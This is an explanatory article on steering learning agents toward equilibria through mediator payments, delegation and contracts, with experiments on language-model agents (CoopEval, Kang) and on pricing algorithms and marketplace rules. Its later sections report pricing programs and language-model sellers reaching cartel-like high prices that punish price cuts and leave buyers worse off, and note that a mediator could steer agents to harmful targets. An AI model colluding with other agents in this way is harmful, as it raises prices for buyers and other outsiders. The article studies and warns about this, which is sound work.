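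The stag hunt is the standard example of agents stuck at a poor equilibrium. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare always earns ½, while stag earns 1 if both hunters choose it and nothing otherwise. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter picks it more than half the time, so two hunters who use multiplicative weights and start with a 10% chance of choosing stag both drift towards hare.

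Suppose a mediator promises 0.6 to anyone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare.

| A hunter's earnings | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag, no promise | 1 | 0 |
| Stag, with the promise | 1 | 0.6 |

Stag is now strictly dominant, meaning it earns more than hare whatever the other hunter does. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays nothing, because the condition for payment is no longer met.

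With a step size of 0.1, the two hunters go from hunting stag 10% of the time to 90% in about 170 rounds. The mediator pays each of them about 19 in total, however long play continues. It could withdraw the promise once both hunt stag more than 50% of the time, because stag then pays better even without it. They reach that point after about 112 rounds, when the mediator has paid each hunter a little over 11.

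Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 under the name k-implementation. The mediator promises each player non-negative payments that make a chosen action at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do. The number k is the amount the mediator pays when everyone plays the chosen actions. They proved that every pure Nash equilibrium has a 0-implementation. The mediator still needs enough money to make the promise credible, even if it never has to pay.

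### The steering problem

Monderer and Tennenholtz assumed that players recognise a dominant action and play it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the agents' average regret, with the mediator's payments included in their earnings, shrinks to zero. The mediator knows the game and a bound on the agents' regret, but not their learning rules. Before each round, it announces what it will pay each agent for each outcome, up to some cap. It must drive both the average payment per round and the gap between the record of play and the target equilibrium to zero over time.

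If the target is a pure equilibrium, the second requirement means that agents depart from it in a shrinking share of rounds. This is weaker than last-iterate convergence, because occasional departures may continue forever.

To work in every game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the stag hunt promise needs a small added bonus, α. Without it, an agent may have an alternative that earns exactly as much as the target action, and a no-regret learner could play that alternative forever. The mediator pays α to an agent that plays its target action when all the others do too, and 1 + α when any other agent deviates. The extra 1 covers the most an agent can lose when others deviate, so the target action is always better than any alternative by at least α.

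Each time an agent strays, it adds at least α to its regret. If its average regret is at most ε, it can stray in at most a fraction ε/α of rounds. With two agents, the mediator's average payment to each is at most about α for the bonus plus ε/α for the rounds in which the other strays. A larger bonus reduces straying but costs more in every round. The total is lowest at α = √ε, where it equals 2√ε. The average regret of common learning rules shrinks like T^(−1/2) over T rounds, so both payments and straying shrink like T^(−1/4).

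Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds the bonus is 0.1, agents stray in at most 10% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.2. With 100 million rounds, all three figures are ten times smaller. The rate is this slow because the method also covers targets with ties. In the stag hunt, the promise of 0.6 keeps stag ahead by at least 0.1 without any bonus, so by the same argument agents stray in at most a fraction ε/0.1 of rounds, which shrinks like T^(−1/2).

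### Why a fixed budget fails

The average payment can approach zero while the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues used a simple coordination game to prove that the total sometimes has to keep growing, and their argument also works in the stag hunt.

Suppose the mediator can spend at most B in total. Both hunting hare remains an equilibrium unless the mediator offers a lone stag hunter more than ½. Suppose also that the hunters both hunt hare whenever that is an equilibrium under the current offers. When it isn't, one of them hunts stag, collects the payment, and later goes back to hare. Each payment is more than ½, so the budget runs out after at most 2B of them, and both hunt hare from then on. These rounds add only a fixed amount to the hunters' total regret, so their average regret still vanishes.

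Such hunters behave strangely, but the no-regret assumption allows it. Hunters using multiplicative weights needed only about 19 each. A mediator that knows the learning rule can therefore budget for that rule, but one that knows only a regret bound needs an open-ended budget.

### When the mediator sees only what happens

In many games, players make several moves and may not see everything that has happened. A full strategy for such a game includes choices for situations that never arise. A platform that runs the agents' code could read these strategies directly. Zhang and colleagues show that if the mediator sees full strategies, payments below a fixed cap are enough to steer agents to the target, again at a rate of T^(−1/4). The mediator adjusts each agent's earnings to what they would have been if everyone else had followed the target, then adds a small bonus for following it.

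An outside mediator sees only the moves that agents make, so no fixed cap on its payments works for every game. The proof uses a larger stag hunt. With ten hunters, chance picks one of eleven equally likely situations. In ten of them, a different hunter acts alone each time and earns ½ for hare or nothing for stag. In the eleventh, the hunters choose in turn, starting from a random one. If any hunter chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone earns nothing. If all ten choose stag, each earns 1. No hunter can tell which situation it is in.

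Suppose everyone chooses hare and the mediator wants everyone to choose stag. It could pay hunters who choose stag when they are alone, but they would still do so after everyone has reached the target, so the payments would never stop. The only other time a payment would help is when a hunter opens the group hunt with stag and the next one chooses hare. A given hunter opens the group hunt with probability 1/110, while hare beats stag by ½ with probability 1/11, so the payment has to exceed 5. With n hunters it has to exceed n/2, which is more than any fixed cap when n is large enough.

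If the payment cap may rise with the planned number of rounds, T, steering is possible again. The mediator pays everyone a small bonus when all have followed the target. When someone deviates, it makes a large payment to those who didn't. These payments give an agent the right incentives only once the others mostly follow the target, so the target isn't dominant and the proof is harder. The guaranteed upper bound on the average payment falls only like T^(−1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds.

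### Why mixed targets need advice

Payments alone can't always keep agents at a mixed equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 otherwise, and a third party loses 10 whenever they match. The best equilibrium for the whole group is for both players to choose at random. But players who randomize are indifferent between their actions, so they have no incentive to keep randomizing, and matching is still an equilibrium when payments are small. Zhang and colleagues proved that players who choose a pure equilibrium whenever one exists under the payments will either keep matching or collect large payments forever.

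The mediator can solve this by drawing the random choices itself. It privately recommends an action to each player and pays the player for following it. "Follow the recommendation" is then a single, definite strategy in a larger game that includes the advice, so the earlier payment schemes apply. The mediator can therefore steer agents to any mixed Nash equilibrium, and to correlated equilibria such as the one the traffic light produces. The payments also keep agents from ignoring the advice, because they reward an agent for following it even while the others don't.

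### How well steering works in experiments

Zhang and colleagues illustrate steering in a stag hunt with hidden information, played by multiplicative-weights learners with a step size of 0.1. From three of the four starting points shown, the learners reached the worse equilibrium without payments and the better one with payments.

They also tested the scheme for outside mediators in standard test games, including a simplified form of poker. The learners used a fast regret-minimising algorithm designed for poker, and the mediator first computed its target, the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The payment sizes from the proof were too extreme to be practical, so the mediator used a fixed large payment and adjusted the small bonus according to how closely the agents were following the target. In most games, a payment cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target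 in a finite number of rounds.

The slow rates in the proof therefore seem pessimistic for ordinary learning algorithms. But the agents in these experiments all used the same well-behaved algorithm, and the mediator knew the game exactly, so the results don't show how well steering would work on a mix of commercial agents whose owners keep changing them.

### Steering without knowing the payoffs

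A real mediator rarely knows what each outcome is worth to the agents. Zhang and colleagues showed how to find the best equilibrium while steering towards it, but in games with several moves their method required the mediator to see the agents' full strategies. They left open whether an outside mediator could do the same.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, showed that a mediator can steer learning agents towards a good equilibrium even if it doesn't know their payoffs. The mediator learns about the payoffs by observing how agents respond to payments. If an agent switches from one action to another once the second carries a payment of 0.3, then the first was worth about 0.3 more to that agent. The algorithm repeatedly narrows the range in which each difference can lie, while also computing a good equilibrium and steering the agents towards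 it. With high probability, both the agents' deviation from the equilibrium and the shortfall from the mediator's best outcome shrink like T^(−1/4) over T rounds, and average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The mediator labels each round with a context, and the result relies on the demanding assumption that every agent keeps a separate memory for each context and has vanishing regret within it. This prevents the mediator's tests from distorting an agent's later behaviour, but owners who write their own agents may have no reason to build them this way. In single-move games, the number of rounds needed for learning is also proportional to the number of joint actions, so the method suits small games best.

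*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that choose quantities, such as how much electricity to use. The planner alternates between payments that test how agents respond and payments based on its current estimates of their costs. The error in these estimates shrinks like t^(−1/2) over t rounds. In this model, agents reach equilibrium in every round, apart from random noise, so the planner doesn't have to deal with slow or cycling learners.

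### Targets that need permanent payments

The average payment can fall to zero only if agents are willing to stay at the target without being paid. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a player whose partner cooperates earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. A mediator that wants both to cooperate must therefore pay each of them at least 2 every round. Their total earnings from the game rise from 2 to 6 a round, so the mediator spends at least 4 a round to create a gain of 4.

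Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, asked whether information could replace some of the mediator's payments. In their game, two players decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The mediator knows and can send public signals. They give examples in which neither signals alone nor signals with vanishing payments can make both players always invest, so the mediator has to keep paying. Signals sent before play begins can give the players a better starting point, which speeds up convergence by a constant factor.

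A mediator that can charge agents as well as pay them avoids this cost. Fines for defecting kept both players cooperating without any money changing hands, and congestion tolls work in a similar way. The incentives of Vasileiou and colleagues separate the effect on behaviour from the net payment. Each agent's charge or subsidy changes at a fixed rate with its own action, and this rate determines behaviour. The planner can then add a constant to set the net payment at the target to any amount, including zero. Permanent payments are therefore a burden mainly for mediators without the authority to impose fines, such as a private adviser to independent firms.

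### Steering by an ordinary player

A player can sometimes steer a learning opponent without a mediator. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) examines when a player can lead the opponent to any chosen mixed strategy through its own play alone. The opponent learns by a continuous-time version of follow the regularised leader, the family that includes multiplicative weights.

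Two conditions are necessary and sufficient for steering a single learner. First, the steering player must have a mixed strategy that uses all its actions and makes the learner indifferent between all of its own, so that playing it keeps the learner's strategy fixed. Second, changes in the steering player's strategy must be able to shift the learner's relative payoffs in every direction. Matching pennies meets both conditions. Playing heads and tails equally often keeps the learner's strategy fixed, and favouring one of them shifts it towards heads or tails. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because defecting always gives the learner a higher payoff, so no pattern of play can lead such a learner to cooperate.

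The stag hunt also meets both conditions. Suppose a learner with a step size of 0.1 starts at 10% stag, and the other hunter hunts stag every time. The learner passes 50% stag after about 44 rounds and 90% after about 88. The other hunter gives up a total payoff of about 10 compared with hunting hare, but this draws the learner to stag without a mediator's promise, and the hunter then earns nearly 1 a round instead of ½.

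A participant could use the same power to harm others. Zhang, Du and Dong warn that it could push learning competitors to non-equilibrium prices that benefit it. In a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner earns at least the value of the game on average, however its opponent steers it, but pricing is not zero-sum. Their theorems show which strategies a participant can steer learners to, but not whether doing so would be profitable. The participant also needs to know the learners' payoffs and learning rules, and the paper gives only sufficient conditions for steering several learners.

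### Players who pay one another

A mediator calculates its payments on the assumption that there are no others. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies owners who let their agents pay other agents during play. Each owner first fixes how much its agent will pay for each outcome, and the no-regret agents then play with these payments added to or subtracted from their payoffs.

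In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 1.01 whenever player 2 cooperates. Player 1's agent still learns to defect. Player 2's agent can then earn 1 by defecting or 1.01 by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate. Player 1 ends up with 5 − 1.01 = 3.99 instead of 1, and player 2 gains slightly. Kolumbus and colleagues proved that in a wide range of games at least one owner gains by offering such payments, so having no payments is unstable. In two-player games, equilibrium payments never leave either player worse off than no payments would.

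People outside the game may lose, however. In a second-price auction for one item, if one bidder values it at $10, another values it at $4, and both bid their values, the first wins and pays $4. The losing bidder earns nothing whether it bids $4 or zero, so a tiny payment from the winner is enough to make it bid zero, and the seller then receives almost nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues proved that equilibria with side payments can lead to such full collusion in second-price auctions with any number of bidders whose values differ. In first-price auctions with two bidders, the seller's revenue is low but stays above zero.

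These results assume that owners know the game, commit to their payment policies and leave them in place long enough for the agents to adapt. They don't show that agents already pay one another, but they do mean that a platform can't rely on a steering scheme designed for isolated agents if the agents can also trade outside the platform. A mediator that steers bidders towards competitive prices would have to detect and ban payments that make collusion more attractive, or offer the bidders more.

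### Who chooses the destination

The mathematics of steering does not require the target to be good for the agents or anyone else. Suppose the two hunters already hunt stag and earn 1 each. A mediator that wants them to hunt hare can promise 0.6 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. That hunter would earn 1.1 instead of 1, so hare becomes strictly dominant. Both hunters end up hunting hare and earning ½ each, and the mediator again pays nothing once they do.

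A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales might likewise prefer an equilibrium with higher prices, and it could lead sellers' agents there as cheaply as to one with lower prices. A successful scheme soon stops paying, so anyone checking on the mediator would learn little from the money it paid out. They would need a record of every payment it offered, including those it never had to make.

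## Language-model agents with mediators and contracts

To keep two players cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that can only advise or pay must pay them every round. If the players let it move for them, it can achieve the same result without paying. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) describes such a mediator as a reliable party that asks players for the right to play on their behalf and then follows a plan fixed in advance. Players can refuse and make their own moves. If the plan makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium. A strong mediated equilibrium also requires that no group of players can gain by refusing together.

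### Delegating in the prisoner's dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators on language models using a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

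| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates, so both players delegating is an equilibrium. A mediator that also cooperated for a lone delegator would fail, because the other player could defect against it and earn 3.

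Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone earns no more than by defecting. The learners' starting probabilities therefore matter. Two players who use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, and start with equal probabilities for all three actions, delegate more than 99% of the time after about 60 rounds. If they start out defecting 99% of the time and delegating 1%, they need over 1,000 rounds to delegate 50% of the time.

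### Keeping delegation attractive

With three or more players, a mediator also has to deal with free riders. Suppose three players can each put 1 unit into a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, they gain ⅓ each and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that contributes for its delegators whenever at least two players delegate therefore gives the third a reason not to delegate.

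Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents. Each agent learned by trial and error to maximise its own reward, while the mediator learned to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only when both agents delegated.

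In the pool game, two agents delegated to this mediator and the third exploited them. Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. An agent that delegates must expect at least as much reward as it would get by refusing, and an agent that refuses must expect no more than it would get by delegating. During training, the mediator gives extra weight to the rewards of delegators that would do better by refusing, and negative weight to the rewards of agents that refuse and would do worse by delegating.

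When two agents delegate, the best mediator under these constraints contributes for them only 75% of the time. The agent that doesn't delegate then has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.75 × ⅔ = 1, the same as it would get by delegating. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. On a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody does, rewards rose from 0.65 without the constraints to 0.89 with them. With 10 or 25 agents, rewards were close to zero without the constraints and above 0.8 with them.

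The constraints also protect agents whose interests differ from the group's. In another game, two agents earn 1 each if they defect and 2 each if they cooperate, but the second agent can instead sacrifice its own payoff so that the first earns 5. The sacrifice raises the total from 4 to 5, so the unconstrained mediator chose it, and the second agent refused to delegate. The constrained mediator chose cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice otherwise, and both agents delegated.

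Longer commitments made the mediator's task easier. In a ten-turn version of the pool game with three agents, the constrained mediator scored 0.48 when agents could leave after every turn and 0.99 when they committed for the whole game. With a long commitment, delegating has to benefit an agent only on average, not at every turn. Ivanov and colleagues gave the mediator access to every agent's observations and rewards during training, which a platform hosting independent firms wouldn't normally have.

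### Contracts between the players

Players can also change each other's incentives by signing a contract that sets payments between them based on their actions. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose the contract requires a player who defects to pay the other 2. A lone defector then earns 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator earns 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each earns 1. Each player therefore earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so once both have signed, they cooperate and neither has to pay.

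Contracts have to bind both players. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that players who commit to payments unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts also need someone to enforce them and a payoff, such as money, that players can transfer. A mediator needs neither, but the players must trust it to act for them.

### The CoopEval experiments

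Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of sustaining cooperation: mediators, contracts, repeating the game with the same partner, and changing partners every round while showing each player its new partner's record. In theory, all four can support full cooperation among self-interested players, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and a small Qwen3 model. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, so that a model could not simply recognise "cooperate". The models played four games:

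- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a three-player public goods game, similar to the pool game but with a smaller return;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2, and the other earns that same price minus 2;
- a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

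The models also had to design the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one, and then all players voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A mediator proposal listed the action to take for each possible number of delegators, and a contract proposal listed a payment for each action.

Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0% is what players earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

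| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Same partner, repeated | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| New partners, with their records | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| New partners, with longer records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

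Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not it used reasoning. The total payoff in the trust game depends only on whether the investor invests, so it doesn't show whether the partner shared the returns.

Mediators and contracts worked well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. In most settings, at least one proposal got everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best action and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Failing to delegate probably did the most harm in the public goods game, where a mediator that contributes only if all three players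 delegate achieves nothing when one of them doesn't.

Contracts raised total payoffs but didn't always spread them evenly. In the public goods game, where full cooperation without net transfers gives each player 1.5, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Claude's figure varied widely between repeats. Contracts may also be needlessly complicated for easier problems. In a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, average payoffs were about 4.3 out of 5 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators and at least 4.9 with partners' records.

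### Selection for higher payoffs

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. All six models started with equal shares of users. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share grew or shrank according to its payoff against the current population. The update rule is multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, applied to shares of users instead of probabilities of actions.

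Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 7% to 2% because users abandoned GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose to between 99% and 100%. Users again abandoned the weaker models, but under these mechanisms the weaker models were the ones that cooperated unreliably.

This simulation reused payoffs from the earlier matches and changed only how common each model was, so the individual models didn't learn. It suggests that competition between models would strengthen these mechanisms if users choose models by their earnings in these games. Real users also care about price and how well a model does other work.

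### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

A player that defects against a fixed partner can expect that partner to retaliate later. If partners change, strangers have to punish the defector, which requires them to judge its record correctly.

Suppose agent A defects against agent B. C meets A next, sees the defection and defects in response. D then meets C, sees only that C defected and punishes C, so the defections spread. A longer record would show D that C was punishing a defector. In theory this extra information helps, but the models cooperated less when they had it.

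The models' behaviour fits this account. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58% of decisions and never mentioned reciprocity.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before there was any record of past play, all the models except the two Gemini models defected 50–100% of the time when partners changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models tended to cooperate more when records were shorter, which suggests that they handled long histories poorly. They also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, which is harder to explain because players then have less reason to protect their reputations.

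### Learning by reasoning over a history

The language models in these experiments keep their parameters fixed during play, and only the record of past moves in the prompt changes. The learning rule of such an agent is its whole mapping from possible histories to choices. Unlike multiplicative weights, this rule has no explicit formula and no step size to adjust. A designer can still decide how much history the agent sees, or give it a procedure for reasoning about that history.

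Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied one such procedure. The agent keeps a list of strategies its opponent might be following and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each after every move. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best reply to it, taking future rounds into account. Kang argues that this random draw describes language models better than the usual assumption that an agent always picks the best action given everything it believes.

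Kang proved that if all agents do this, under certain assumptions, their play eventually comes as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each agent's opponent is learning too, but if the opponent's procedure never changes, its mapping from histories to moves is fixed, so the agent can learn about that mapping even though the opponent's moves vary.

The proof first uses a 1962 result showing that an agent's forecasts of future play become accurate along the path that play takes, provided its initial beliefs don't rule out what actually happens. Kang then bounds how much payoff an agent can lose by replying to a single random draw from its beliefs. As a share of the payoff range, this loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10%, the bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99%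 and 1%, it is about 0.02. Eventually every agent plays a nearly best reply to a nearly correct forecast, so their joint play is close to an equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result, which concerned rules without memory that had to work in every game. Kang excludes some games, including rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. A game is excluded if every player would do worse by having to announce a single action in advance than under the worst its opponents could otherwise inflict on it. In matching pennies, for example, a player who announces heads loses 1 for certain, whereas one who chooses heads or tails with equal probability loses nothing on average.

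The most demanding assumption, called "a grain of truth", is that each agent's list includes its opponent's actual strategy. Play must also reveal enough for the agent to rule out every listed strategy that calls for a different reply. If the opponent is another reasoning agent, its actual strategy is its entire procedure for updating beliefs and choosing replies. A short list of simple strategies, such as "cooperate until the other defects", may not include anything equivalent. The grain-of-truth assumption would be especially hard to meet for agents from different companies.

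The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating under threat of punishment if players care enough about the future. Kang also analysed simpler agents that predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it. If their predictions become accurate, they settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game, which is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

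### Kang's experiments

Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, play five repeated games for at least 200 rounds. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a game about competing sellers' promotions. The model either answered directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move before acting, or followed the full procedure. The table shows how often play in rounds 190–200 matched each target, averaged over 20 runs per game.

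| Target | Direct answer | Predict next move | Infer strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A specific cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same pattern, with payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first target is easy to meet, because both mutual defection and mutual cooperation satisfy it in the prisoner's dilemma. For the other two targets, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. In the last row, each agent also had to learn its own payoffs from noisy private observations.

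The large gap between the procedures supports Kang's argument that sustaining cooperation requires planning beyond the next move. It is weaker evidence of what a language model does unaided, because in the full procedure the model only named the opponent's likely strategy. Ordinary software then simulated possible replies and picked the best one. Both players also used the same model and procedure, so their lists of strategies suited each other.

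Models without such software can still cooperate, despite the zeros for the simpler procedures. In CoopEval, they got 77% of the gains from cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kang's version was riskier, since a lone cooperator lost 5 while mutual cooperation earned 3, and the two studies also used different models and prompts.

### Larger, longer and less trustworthy settings

None of these studies resembles a market with thousands of agents. CoopEval's games had two or three players and Kang's had two. Ivanov and colleagues tested up to 25 agents, but only in a one-round game with two basic actions. Voting on proposals and getting every member to sign a contract could both become much harder in a large group.

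The experiments were also short. CoopEval's repeated games lasted 15 rounds and Kang's a little over 200. In a long deployment, owners would replace their models or rewrite their prompts, so the opponent's strategy would no longer be the fixed mapping that Kang's theorem requires. CoopEval also did not test agents that owners had fine-tuned or given extra software for strategic play.

All the studies of mediators assume that the mediator carries out its announced plan, and none tested one that lies, favours a client or is compromised by an attacker. Even an honest plan that everyone accepts can split the gains unevenly. In the game with the sacrifice, the plan with the highest total payoff uses sacrifice half the time. The first agent then earns 3.5 on average and the second earns 1, the same as it would get if both defected. A biased mediator could therefore give one side nearly all the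 gains without making the other side leave.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. In their traveler's dilemma, the players are sellers, and the "cooperative" outcome is for both to charge the highest price. Mediators raised the sellers' average earnings from about 2.2 to 4.0, and contracts raised them to 4.1. In a real market this would be a cartel, so a platform that offered mediators or contracts to sellers' agents would need a way to deter collusion, such as the sanctions researchers have tried on colluding language models.

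## Marketplace rules for pricing agents

Sellers' software can reach cartel prices without a mediator or a contract. A marketplace can make this harder by choosing which offers buyers see or by penalising sellers.

### How two learning sellers kept prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two pricing programs compete. Each program sells one product, which costs 1 to make. The products are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. In every round, each program chooses one of 15 prices at the same time as the other. If they played only one round, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93.

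The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the two prices in the previous round. That makes 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate for the next round).

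Here α is the step size and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on the future. The programs pick prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. They don't communicate and start with no information about demand.

In nearly all runs the programs settled, meaning that neither changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, prices became constant in 64% of runs, alternated between two levels in 24% and followed longer cycles in the rest. On a scale where 0% is the profit from one-round competition and 100% is the profit from full collusion, the programs averaged 85%. Other settings for learning and experimentation gave between 70% and 90%.

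When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. Each seller then earns 0.32 a round instead of 0.22, according to the model's demand formula. Buyers' surplus, which is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay, falls from 0.72 to 0.44, a loss larger than the two sellers' combined gain.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that cutting prices would raise their profit. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single round. When it cut from 1.78 to 1.58, its profit in that round rose from 0.32 to about 0.35. In the next round, its rival charged about 1.54 on average. The first program, free to choose again, charged about the same and earned only 0.25. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Cuts from 1.78 reduced the first program's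 discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and price cuts in general were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

This kind of punishment requires memory and patience. Programs that couldn't condition on past prices earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. Impatient programs (δ = 0.35) scored 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for 12%. Adding sellers weakened collusion but didn't end it, with scores of 64% for three sellers and 56% for four.

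Learning took 850,000 rounds on average with mid-range settings, or about 19 months if sellers change their prices every minute. But prices started to rise much earlier.

### Which algorithms behave this way

Other learning rules can give competitive results. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on Cournot markets, in which firms choose quantities and total supply determines the price. In some of these markets, no-regret learners converge to the one-round equilibrium. The paper also cites a 2023 paper by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, which suggests that some apparently collusive prices come from too little experimentation.

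Calvano and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak. In that experiment, Q-learning firms restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future, although such firms can't sustain a threat of punishment. The difference matters because owners have a reason to fix software that misses profitable price cuts, but not if the high price is the best reply to a rival that punishes cuts.

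Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that algorithmic pricing was associated with higher margins.

### Showing buyers only the cheapest sellers

An online marketplace can change the game between sellers by choosing which of them buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies a rule called price-directed prominence, which shows buyers only the k sellers with the lowest prices. The marketplace breaks ties at random, and the sellers it doesn't show sell nothing.

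The rule lowers prices but also reduces choice. The table applies their model to the two-seller market above, with k = 1.

| | Both sellers shown | Only the cheaper seller shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | price 1.47, buyers' surplus 0.72 | price 1.00, buyers' surplus 1.00 |
| Sellers collude fully | price 1.93, buyers' surplus 0.33 | price 1.80, buyers' surplus 0.29 |

When sellers compete to be shown, they lower their prices to cost. Without the rule limiting which products are shown, competing sellers charge more than μ above cost, where μ measures how distinct the products are. In the formula for buyers' surplus, a price increase of μ has the same effect as removing 63% of the products. Buyers therefore gain from the rule as long as the marketplace shows more than about 37% of the products.

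When sellers collude, the lower price does not make up for the lost choice. The rule also does not break up a patient cartel. If n sellers all charge the cartel price, random tie-breaking shows each of them once every n rounds on average. A seller that undercuts slightly wins the whole market for one round, but earns nothing once the others retaliate by pricing at cost. Undercutting is therefore not profitable if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is ½ for two sellers. Software that reprices within minutes has a δ close to 1, because the next round's profit arrives almost immediately.

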